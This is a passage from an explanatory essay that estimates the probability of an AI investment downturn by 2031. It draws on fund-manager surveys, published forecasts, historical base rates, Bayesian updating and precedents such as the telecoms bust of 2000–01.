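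Reports of the same survey can differ on its size. Lichtenberg reports 202 managers with $550 billion for November 2025, while Bank of Scotland's *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets* reports 172 managers with $475 billion. The larger count probably includes managers who answered only the regional questions.

Opinion about spending cuts changed much faster. In August 2026, 21% of managers expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut that year and 71% expected none (Jones, 2026, *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August*). The August question covered less than five months and the November one covered six, which explains part of the rise to 52%. The rest probably reflects the American midterm elections, because John links the fall in technology shares to fears that data-centre spending would slow after them. The Democrats won both houses of Congress,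 which only 23% of managers had expected in August.

Bank of America also asks managers to name the biggest "tail risk", meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. The share naming an AI bubble has risen and fallen several times. 卜's *高处不胜寒？* (roughly "Lonely at the top?") gives the figures for spring 2026, and Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) gives the latest two.

| Survey | Managers naming an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk | Reported by |
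|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 33% | Lichtenberg |
| November 2025 | 45% | Lichtenberg |
| February 2026 | 25% | Henderson |
| April 2026 | 5% | 卜 |
| June 2026 | 28% | 卜 |
| July 2026 | 45% | Jones |
| August 2026 | 32% | Jones |
| October 2026 | 23% | Kommersant |
| November 2026 | 34% | Kommersant |

Managers choose one risk from a list, so the share naming an AI bubble drops whenever another risk worries them more. That share fell by nine-tenths between November 2025 and April 2026, when 44% chose geopolitical conflict, and had recovered by July. The chance of an AI collapse can't plausibly have changed that much. In October the leading worry was a disorderly rise in bond yields. Even in November 2026, with AI shares well into their fall, fewer managers named an AI bubble than a year earlier.

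### Why "we are in a bubble" is not a probability

In November 2025, 53% of managers said AI shares were in a bubble. That is a judgement about prices at the time, not a forecast of when they will fall or what will happen to funding afterwards. In the same survey 53% said AI was already making companies more productive, so some managers must have held both views. In Bank of America's June 2026 survey, which asked what stage of a boom AI shares had reached, 56% chose "boom", 21% chose "euphoria" and 9% chose the stage at which large investors start to sell. Someone who chose "euphoria" presumably expects a fall, but might think it is two months or two years away.

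The share of respondents who expect an event is also different from its probability. The 52% who expected a hyperscaler to cut spending presumably thought a cut more likely than not, but they didn't say how much more likely. The same survey result could therefore come from groups with different average estimates. If the 52% put the chance at 60% on average and everyone else put it at 20%, the average for the whole group would be 41%. If the two figures were 95% and 45%, the average would be 71%.

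Even if one company were certain to cut its spending, that would not amount to a winter. Henderson reports that the four biggest American technology companies together planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026. If one of them accounted for a quarter of that and cut its budget by a fifth, the total would fall by 5%, far short of the halving in the working definition. Stanford HAI's figures, which leave out data centres, would not change.

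The managers' trades were milder than their statements. They cut their technology holdings by more than in any month since June 2006, but on balance they still held more technology shares than their benchmarks, the indexes against which clients judge them. Only 3% predicted a recession. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that just 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. Another figure, also 38%, is the share of managers who thought hyperscalers' bonds were the most likely origin of a credit crisis. It is arguably more relevant here than the other 38%, because a boom that runs on debt can end when lenders stop lending, even if borrowers still want to spend.

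Individual experts often avoid numbers too. Lichtenberg quotes the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, who said in November 2025 that a potentially catastrophic market and economic crisis was more likely than at "any time in the last 20 years". That sounds alarming because the period includes 2008, but it is consistent with a chance of either 5% or 50%.

### Grunewald's 5%

Erich Grunewald's forecast of March 2023 has a number, an end date and a test. He gave a 5% chance that yearly global investment in AI would fall by at least 50% by 2030. He was answering William Eden, who thought AI was in "a classic bubble scenario" and made three arguments:

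- AI systems were too unreliable and too hard to inspect for the work that is worth most.
- They would not get much better, because the computing power available worldwide would grow at most another hundredfold.
- They would not earn much. A ChatGPT query cost perhaps three to five times as much as a web search, in a business where a 10% improvement counts as a triumph.

Grunewald started from the causes of the two standard AI winters and considered the main one to be AI's failure to produce impressive results. He thought investors would have kept paying through a recession or a cut in academic grants if the programs had worked well, but the expert systems of the 1980s worked only within narrow limits. On this view, the chance of another winter depends mostly on whether AI proves useful enough to satisfy its funders.

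Grunewald then replied to Eden's arguments. He said that AI looks unreliable because people pay attention to the hardest things it can do, at which it often fails, and stop noticing the tasks it has mastered. In 2021 someone had tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on sorting lists of ten single-digit numbers, and it sorted at best two lists out of 50. When Grunewald gave ChatGPT the same kind of task two years later, it sorted five out of five. He accepted that self-driving cars had stayed unreliable for much longer, but argued that driving involves many tasks and failing at any one of them can cause a crash, whereas most uses of a chatbot can tolerate mistakes.

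Grunewald thought that chips could keep improving for decades, and that companies could train larger models anyway by spending more. He noted that predictions of the end of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, had a poor record. In late 2019, Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance that it would end by 2025. By 2023, he thought the chance was a few per cent at most.

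He used an estimate that ChatGPT's hardware cost $700,000 a day to run, or about $1.60 a month for each of its 13 million daily users, compared with a subscription price of $20. He expected falling hardware costs to close the cost gap with web search within three to six years and thought products like ChatGPT would be profitable within two years if they weren't already.

Grunewald was right that people would want the products. OpenAI had forecast revenue of $1 billion for 2024 and took in about $3.7 billion. But it also lost about $5 billion that year, so the early profits did not arrive, and the boom has depended more on investors' patience than he expected.

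Another of Grunewald's premises no longer holds. He argued that AI could fall short of its grandest promises without a winter because investors were betting on ordinary products. His evidence was that they were putting only hundreds of millions of dollars into each company, far less than they would if they expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years. Companies building frontier models raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. By Grunewald's test, investors now expect much more than useful office software, so they would be more disappointed if AI fell short.

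One of his warning signs has arguably already appeared. He named three likely causes of a winter: good training data running out, AI staying poor at problems unlike those it was trained on, and larger models no longer getting better. His example of the last was a GPT-5 that used far more computing power than GPT-4 and turned out unimpressive. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted it had "totally screwed up" the launch. Private investment in AI still more than doubled that year. Progress did not end, so this is a much weaker test than a real end to progress would be, but it is some evidence that one public disappointment is not enough to start a winter.

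### Why others gave much higher numbers

Readers of Grunewald's essay objected to his test. One put the chance that AI investment would halve above 30%, because investment in internet companies had probably halved after 2000 even as people used the internet more every year. This reader expected an "AI autumn" in which money kept coming but progress slowed and the hype faded. Another put the chance of a huge fall in investment "way higher than 30%", because investment rises and falls with the economy.

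Grunewald agreed that his test for a winter was generous. He said he had chosen it deliberately so that a winter would look unlikely even on terms that favoured Eden. This makes his 5% a bolder claim than it appears, because his estimate would have to be lower under a stricter definition. He added that most of the objections elsewhere came from people who thought he had made a winter sound too likely.

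As the boom has grown, better-funded years can count as winters under Grunewald's rule. If private investment halved from its 2025 level of $344.7 billion, that would count as a winter, and companies that had planned for continued growth might well agree. But investment would still be about $172 billion, more than in any year before 2025.

The reader's 30% is also closer than Grunewald's 5% to the historical base rate, which is about 22% for the same seven years by the Jeffreys formula. A forecaster who starts from that rate needs much stronger reasons to go down to 5% than to go up to 30%.

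The highest estimate came from a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, who in August 2024 gave a chance of 80% or more that within five years AI would see a large fall in investment and a matching crash in AI shares, both lasting at least three months. The user argued that companies could not go on spending over $600 billion a year on AI while earning little revenue and no profit. The user called such a downturn an AI winter, but this test is looser than Grunewald's because three months is a short time and "large" has no number attached.

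The definition explains only part of the gap. A chance of 80% over five years implies a yearly rate of about 32%, more than forty times the rate implied by Grunewald's 5%. The estimate also changed several times in less than a year. It rose to 90%, returned to 80%, and dropped to 40% after the user decided that technology leaders had gained more influence over the Trump administration than expected. It then climbed in steps to 70% as Microsoft cancelled data-centre deals and DeepSeek undercut American models.

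Some of those changes were responses to real news, but a forecast that moves by 50 percentage points and then most of the way back rests mainly on the forecaster's latest impression. The 70% estimate came with reasons for and against a crash, with possible military funding among those against, but no count of past cases. If the forecaster had started from a base rate, the same news would have moved the estimate from a fixed starting point.

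Other published forecasts concern only symptoms of a winter. Stringham cites a 2025 prediction by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel more than 40% of their projects with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) by the end of 2027. Ted Senator lists abandoned pilot projects among the signs of a winter. But companies can cancel 40% of their projects and still spend more on AI every year if they start enough new ones.

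Emerj, a company that publishes research on business uses of AI, answered the title question of *Will There Be Another Artificial Intelligence Winter?* with "Probably Not". It thought the hype was unlikely to disappoint venture capitalists and governments badly enough to cause another winter. It gave no numerical probability and noted that researchers disagreed.

### The record of past warnings

Warnings of a winter have been common since the present boom took hold, and people who dismiss the latest ones usually point to the earlier ones. To score them fairly, a reader needs rules fixed in advance. Under the rules here, a warning has failed if it meets two conditions:

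- The person said that a downturn was coming or had begun, and did not merely raise the possibility.
- No winter under the working definition began by the date given, or within three years if the person gave no date.

| Warning | What the person said | Three years ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendan Dixon, 2018 | Did not expect a winter, though he later recalled predicting one | 2021 | Not a clear warning |
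| Brent Goldfarb, 2019 | A bubble was "certainly" forming in machine learning | 2022 | No claim about when it would burst |
| Sebastian Schuchmann, August 2019 | Conditions "may" lead to a winter | August 2022 | Cannot fail |
| Conference panellists, December 2019 | AI was already cooling | December 2022 | Failed |
| William Eden, by March 2023 | A winter was looming | March 2026 | Failed |
| Marcus, August 2023 | Generative AI might turn out to be a dud | August 2026 | Cannot fail as a winter forecast |

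Only two of the six warnings were specific enough to be proved wrong, and both were wrong. The 2019 panellists' forecast would look more accurate under a looser definition of an AI winter, since corporate investment in AI fell by 30% in 2022, just within their three-year window. But investment had grown so much before the fall that it was still about three times its 2018 level afterwards. A looser definition does not help Eden's warning, because private investment more than tripled between 2023 and 2025.

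This record is hard to use because the remaining warnings cannot be clearly judged right or wrong. Schuchmann's "may" fits either outcome, and a conditional warning may go untested. In August 2024 an AI researcher quoted by the forum user said that investment would probably not last unless the leading companies soon delivered on their promises of reasoning and planning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model the following month, so the warning was never tested.

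The two failed warnings are also limited evidence. No AI winter began between December 2019 and August 2026. The chance of a quiet stretch that long would be 83% if the yearly rate were 2.9%, as the standard count suggests, and 21% if the odds of a winter were even over any three years, as the people issuing warnings claimed. The quiet stretch is therefore about four times as likely under the base rate as under the pessimists' odds, but this does not mean that the next warning will be wrong.

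### Marcus and Cahn in November 2026

The longest-running of these warnings comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University (not the Marcus who bet on AI revenue). In August 2023, he wrote in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* that generative AI revenue was reportedly in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while valuations assumed markets worth trillions. He warned that the revenue "might never come". In *The AI bubble is all over now baby*, he added a technical reason. He thought large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could not become reliable because they have no internal model of the world, and that profits would stay limited without reliability. He expected the boom to start to unwind once investors understood this.

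On 13 November 2026, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that events had borne out his earlier predictions, and that the fall in AI valuations looked like "a bubble popping". Over six months, shares in Nvidia had fallen 29%, Oracle 35% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, 54%. Investors had also cut their estimate of Anthropic's value by about a quarter in a few weeks.

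Marcus's explanation was that Nvidia had been investing in the companies that buy its chips, and many of them depended on the money. With Jensen Huang out as chief executive, he thought the interim head, Colette Kress, might stop supporting them. He was making this point on live television when news broke that Nscale, one of the smaller computing companies, had committed to more than it could pay for.

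Marcus predicted that companies training similar models on similar data would struggle to keep a lead, that prices would fall, and that profits would be hard to make. Prices did fall, and OpenAI and Anthropic have yet to show steady profits. But he was wrong to doubt their revenue, since OpenAI alone took in roughly $13 billion in 2025. He admits that the high valuations lasted "a lot longer" than he expected, and says he could not predict the timing because it depends on when investors change their minds.

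That admission matters because people had declared Marcus right before. In August 2025, after the GPT-5 launch and an MIT report that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, Lichtenberg described a backlash that was validating Marcus. Nvidia's shares reached their record more than thirteen months later. The events of late 2026 were more serious, but part of Marcus's November case weakened within weeks, when Huang returned to Nvidia and Anthropic's share offering, which Marcus had thought was in danger, went ahead.

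David Cahn, an early-stage investor who had questioned the scale of AI spending, took a different view of the same fall. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) wrote on 30 November that investors had finally realised that capital spending was unsustainable, particularly because so much of the money circulated between the same companies. But he thought they were wrong to equate that spending with AI. He argued that the technology was improving faster than before and had recently become good at hardware engineering and chip design.

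Cahn also said that in June people in Silicon Valley had boasted of owning shares in SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker, and that by November nobody would admit to it. He said his work gave him data six months to a year before the wider market saw it. If he is right, the progress he describes should be visible in companies' results between about May and November 2027. Until then, readers have to take his evidence on trust, and as an investor in young AI companies he has an obvious interest in believing it.

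Marcus and Cahn agree that companies have spent too much on data centres, but disagree about whether AI products will justify a large industry once that spending falls. If Marcus is right, investors who have lost money on data centres will find little else in AI worth funding, and funding will stay low. If Cahn is right, start-ups that use cheaper computing power will attract new money, much as internet companies did after the crash of 2000. Share prices fall in both cases, so the losses of autumn 2026 do not show who is right. The amounts that AI companies raise in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence.

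## Combining the estimates into a forecast

Published estimates of the chance of an AI downturn range from 5% to 80%. Averaging them would be meaningless, because they refer to different events over periods from a few months to seven years. A forecaster has to choose one event, then work out what each estimate implies about it.

In this example, the forecast event happens if global AI investment in any calendar year through 2031 is at least 50% below the highest earlier year, after adjusting for inflation. Investment means the money that AI companies raise plus the capital spending of the largest cloud companies. This test is easier to meet than the working definition of a winter, which requires two low years in a row.

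The outcome depends mostly on the cloud companies' spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Frontier model companies raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of the year. If they raised nothing next year and the cloud companies' spending stayed level, the combined total would fall by only about 29%.

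### Putting the estimates on one scale

If p is the chance of an event over a number of years, and the risk is the same every year, the chance in a single year is

1 − (1 − p)^(1/years)

Grunewald's *The Prospect of an AI Winter* gives a 5% chance for the period from March 2023 to the start of 2030, or about 0.8% a year. The bet between Remmelt and Marcus implied a 16.7% chance over about a year and a half, or about 11% a year.

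| Estimate | Event | Stated chance | Period in years | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald | AI investment halves | 5% | 6.75 | 0.8% |
| Standard count of winters | A winter begins | 16% | 5 | 3.4% |
| Reader of Grunewald's essay | AI investment halves | Over 30% | 6.75 | Over 5% |
| Manifold, deliberate winter | People halt AI progress for a year | 24% | 5.3 | 5% |
| Remmelt and Marcus | AI companies' revenue collapses | 16.7% | 1.5 | 11% |
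| Manifold, bubble pops before 2028 | Shares crash or funding dips, with headlines | 39% | 1.7 | 25% |
| Polymarket, to June 2027 | Mostly a crash in chip shares | 21% | 0.77 | 26% |
| Effective Altruism Forum user | Large fall in investment and shares for three months | 80% | 5 | 28% |

The bet's figure is about three times Grunewald's. When both are converted to the same time span, it is about fifteen times as high, because Grunewald allowed far longer for his event to happen. Most of the remaining gap exists because the estimates are for different events. The three highest are for events that a crash in share prices or a dip of a few months could satisfy. The estimates for a halving of investment or a standard winter are all much lower.

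People who forecast the same event still disagree by a factor of six or seven. Using the same test, Grunewald got 0.8% a year and his reader got more than 5%. Marcus put the chance of a revenue collapse at 4%, or 2.7% a year, while Remmelt put the chance of the same collapse at 25%, or 17.5% a year.

Converting in the other direction, from a short period to a much longer one, can be misleading. Compounding Polymarket's 26% a year over five years would give nearly 80%, but traders were already nervous when they set that price, and it covered only nine months, so it is weak evidence about 2030.

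### Choosing a starting probability

The historical record gives a range of about 10% to 27% for a winter beginning within five years, depending on which winters count. The standard count of two winters gives 16%, which is the starting point for this forecast.

That figure refers to a slightly different event. A winter that began in mid-2031 would not show up as a halving by the end of that year, and allowing only four years for the onset lowers the 16% to 13%. But the test is easier to meet because it requires only one bad year. Neither correction is precise enough to justify moving the starting point, but a forecaster who counts only boom years as exposure should start at 26%, near the top of the range.

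### Updating with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if investment is going to halve, divided by the chance of seeing it if investment is not going to halve. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of a halving, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

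1. A 16% chance is odds of 0.16/0.84, or 0.19.
2. If the evidence is three times as likely before a halving, the new odds are 0.57.
3. Dividing 0.57 by 1.57 turns the odds back into a probability of 36%.

If the evidence is half as likely before a halving as otherwise, the odds fall to 0.095 and the probability to 9%. The choice of ratio can therefore move the forecast from 9% to 36%, so the arithmetic doesn't help a forecaster who picks the ratio by feel.

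### What followed earlier share crashes

The main new evidence is the fall in AI shares since October 2026. The best-documented precedent is the telecommunications bust that began in 2000. From March 2000 to September 2001, shares in makers of communication equipment fell 86%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Shares in long-distance carriers, which bought the equipment, fell 65%.

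Capital spending fell after share prices did. Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003* (2001) reports the consultancy RHK's estimates for North American network operators of $92 billion in 2000 and $66 billion in 2001, and its forecast of $53 billion for 2002, a 42% fall in two years. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, estimates that local carriers' capital spending fell about 50% from its 2000 peak.

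The broader technology sector fared much better. American investment in information technology grew by an average of 24% a year from 1995 to 2000, after inflation. It fell by nearly 11% in 2001 and then recovered, according to the San Francisco Fed's *IT Investment* (2005). The same crash in technology shares was followed by a halving in one industry but only a modest dip in the wider sector.

AI investment in 2026 looks more like telecoms than like the whole sector, because a few large buyers account for most of it. But *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that the telecoms boom and bust make sense only in light of technological and regulatory changes specific to that industry. The Dallas Fed also describes an unprecedented mismatch between supply and demand in telecoms, whereas AI computing power was still scarce in late 2026.

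Three more recent crashes involve AI itself.

| Crash in shares | Investment in the same technology | Fell 30%? | Fell 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom equipment, 2000–01, −86% | Local carriers' capital spending fell about 50% | Yes | Just about |
| Nvidia, 2018, −56% | Corporate AI investment rose the next year | No | No |
| Chip makers, 2022, −46% | Corporate AI investment fell 44%, or about 50% after inflation, and private investment fell 28% | On the corporate measure | Borderline |
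| Nvidia, early 2025, −37% | Private AI investment more than doubled | No | No |

Counting only telecoms, one of the four crashes led to a halving. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/6, or 33%, which is odds of 0.5. Dividing by the starting odds of 0.19 gives a likelihood ratio of 2.6. The sample is tiny, and it includes telecoms because that bust was famous, so the true ratio is probably lower.

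Nvidia's shares fell by half twice in the eight years from 2018 to 2025, so a fall of that size happens in about one year in four without a clear halving of AI investment. Even if every halving of investment came with such a fall, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.25, or 4.

Timing lowers the ceiling further, because there is no reason to expect a halving that starts in 2030 to come with a share crash in 2026. If onsets are spread evenly over five years, about two-fifths fall in the next two years. Suppose these early halvings always come with a crash now, and later ones do a quarter of the time, as in any other year. The chance of seeing this crash before a halving is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 55%. Dividing that by the usual 25% gives a ratio of 2.2, so about 2 is a reasonable ratio for the fall in AI shares, and 3 is on the high side.

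### What the cloud companies plan to spend

The companies' plans suggest the opposite. Fitzgerald reports that the four largest spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The top end of their combined guidance for the whole year fell by $5 billion, but only because other firms were late in delivering computing capacity to Microsoft. Their early guidance for 2027 is that spending will rise again, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down.

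The research firm TrendForce has a higher forecast, in which nine American and Chinese cloud companies spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Such growth would make a halving less likely soon but easier later, because the peak would be higher. If those companies reached $1.5 trillion and then halved their spending, they would still spend about $750 billion, compared with roughly $465 billion in 2025.

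Demand was also strong. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said it still exceeded supply. Thoelcke (2026) found in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that analysts were trimming their spending forecasts in November while companies that rent out AI chips described customers lined up for years.

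This evidence is weaker than the size of the numbers suggests. Telecoms investors also expected years of strong growth in demand, and carriers' spending peaked in the same year that their suppliers' shares began to fall. If companies plan an increase two times in three before a halving and nine times in ten otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 0.67/0.9, or about 0.75. These frequencies are guesses, but a ratio far below 0.75 would mean that companies usually see a bust coming, and the telecoms carriers did not.

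How the companies pay for all this is more worrying. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had $62.4 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) over the year to September, 70% less than a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's had turned negative by October, and that its shares fell despite earnings that looked strong at first glance. S&P Global Ratings expects six large spenders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to burn cash in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

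They are borrowing to cover the difference. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice the 2025 figure, about 8% of all bonds from companies with strong credit ratings, and about two-fifths of the four companies' planned capital spending. For AI as a whole, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives totals of $599 billion and, from Federal Reserve data that leave out some private placements, over $680 billion.

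Debt understates what the companies owe. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capital spending for 2026. Adding leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to the largest cloud companies' debt brings their potential exposure to just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Commitments like these make spending harder to cut in 2027 and leave a company less room to adjust gradually if its revenue falls short.

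The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. It adds that such spillovers had so far been limited.

Investors sold AI shares partly because of the cash flow and the borrowing, so the ratio of 2 for the share fall already includes much of the effect of the debt. Multiplying by another ratio for the debt would count that part twice. The combined ratio is 2 × 0.75, or 1.5, which raises the estimate from 16% to 22%. The table shows how the estimate changes with other choices.

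| Starting probability | Ratio of 0.5 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 14% | 25% |
| 16% | 9% | 22% | 36% |
| 27% | 16% | 36% | 53% |

### Outcomes without a precedent

The calculation so far assumes the next five years will resemble earlier booms. Grunewald named several possible causes of a winter that don't fit that pattern, including restrictive laws, a spectacular accident and a conflict between great powers. AI could also transform the economy before investors lose patience.

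A legal slowdown that halved investment would count as a winter, since the definition doesn't depend on the cause. Not every legal slowdown would halve investment, because companies forbidden to train stronger models could keep building data centres to run the ones they have. The 24% price on Manifold's question about a deliberate winter is a rough guide to the chance of a slowdown, although that question concerns AI capabilities.

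If AI instead transformed the economy, a halving would be unlikely because the spending would pay for itself. The research house BCA put the chance of artificial general intelligence that justifies the most optimistic hopes at 5%, according to *An ’AI winter’ is likely within one to three years, BCA warns*. The dates that Amodei and Hassabis have given for human-level AI suggest a higher figure for the period to 2031, though both have an interest in giving early dates.

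A forecaster quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter* pointed out that the cost of the largest training run had grown about 300-fold in five years, from around $5 million in 2020. Another five years at that pace would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which the forecaster thought no company could afford. On this argument, either AI automates much of the economy by the end of the decade, or progress slows. The limit now looks less firm, because $500 billion is a third of what TrendForce expects nine companies together to spend in 2027. Growth at that pace still has to end at some point, but growth can slow without a fall of half.

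To include these outcomes, a forecaster assigns each one a probability and a chance that investment halves if it happens, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. The weights below are illustrative.

| Outcome by 2031 | Probability | Chance that investment halves | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate slowdown | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| AI transforms the economy | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Neither | 60% | 22% | 13% |
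| **Total** | **100%** | | **24%** |

The total is close to 22% because the two unusual outcomes, a slowdown and a transformed economy, shift it in opposite directions. Giving a slowdown a 5% chance and a transformed economy a 40% chance would lower the total to 17%. Giving them 35% and 5% would raise it to 31%.

The outcomes can also overlap. Grunewald could imagine investment halving and AI still transforming the economy within the following five years, so forecasting a drop in investment does not imply that AI will fail.

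### The same calculation for a 30% fall

A smaller fall has happened more often, so the starting probability is higher. Counting the 2022 dip with the two standard winters gives three onsets in 70 years, or 21% over five years. Stanford HAI's corporate series has one such fall in 12 yearly changes, which gives 41%, but this is probably too high because the series leaves out the cloud companies' own spending. A starting probability of 30% lies between these estimates.

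Two of the four share crashes came before a 30% fall in at least one measure of investment, so Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of such a fall after a crash. The odds at 50% are 2.3 times the odds at 30%, close to the earlier result. Applying the same combined ratio of 1.5 raises the chance of a fall from 30% to 39%. Allowing for unusual outcomes changes the estimate to 38%, assuming a 65% chance of such a fall in a slowdown and 10% in a transformed economy.

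A 30% fall by 2031 is about 1.5 times as likely as a 50% fall. The range for a 30% fall is also wide, from 12%, with a starting probability of 21% and a ratio of 0.5, to 68%, with a starting probability of 41% and a ratio of 3.

### Common errors

Readers can usually spot the following mistakes in a forecast without redoing the arithmetic.

- **Switching definitions midway.** The past cases meet one test and the forecast uses another. BCA called an AI winter "likely" within one to three years, but meant slower growth in data-centre spending and a correction in technology shares. It gave only 15% to a scenario with badly misallocated data-centre investment and a productivity bust. Anyone who sets "likely" beside a 16% base rate is comparing two different events.
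- **Counting the same evidence twice.** Several items on the list have one cause. 虎嗅网 counts 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international bodies and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, against fewer than ten in the previous decade. Many of these institutions were looking at the same share prices and borrowing. A forecaster who doubled the odds once for Nvidia's fall, again for investors' gloom and again for the warnings would go from 16% to 60%.
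- **Giving a single number without a range.** The forecast has a decimal point but no sign of what would change it. The 24% above depends on a starting probability that could be 10% or 27% and a ratio that could be 0.5 or 3, so "24.3%" would be absurd. An honest version is "about one in four, and anywhere from 5% to 50% is defensible".
- **Treating a share crash as a winter.** All the evidence consists of prices. Investors can become choosier without leaving, which is how Mathis (2026), in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, describes the "rational exuberance phase" that some saw in October 2026.
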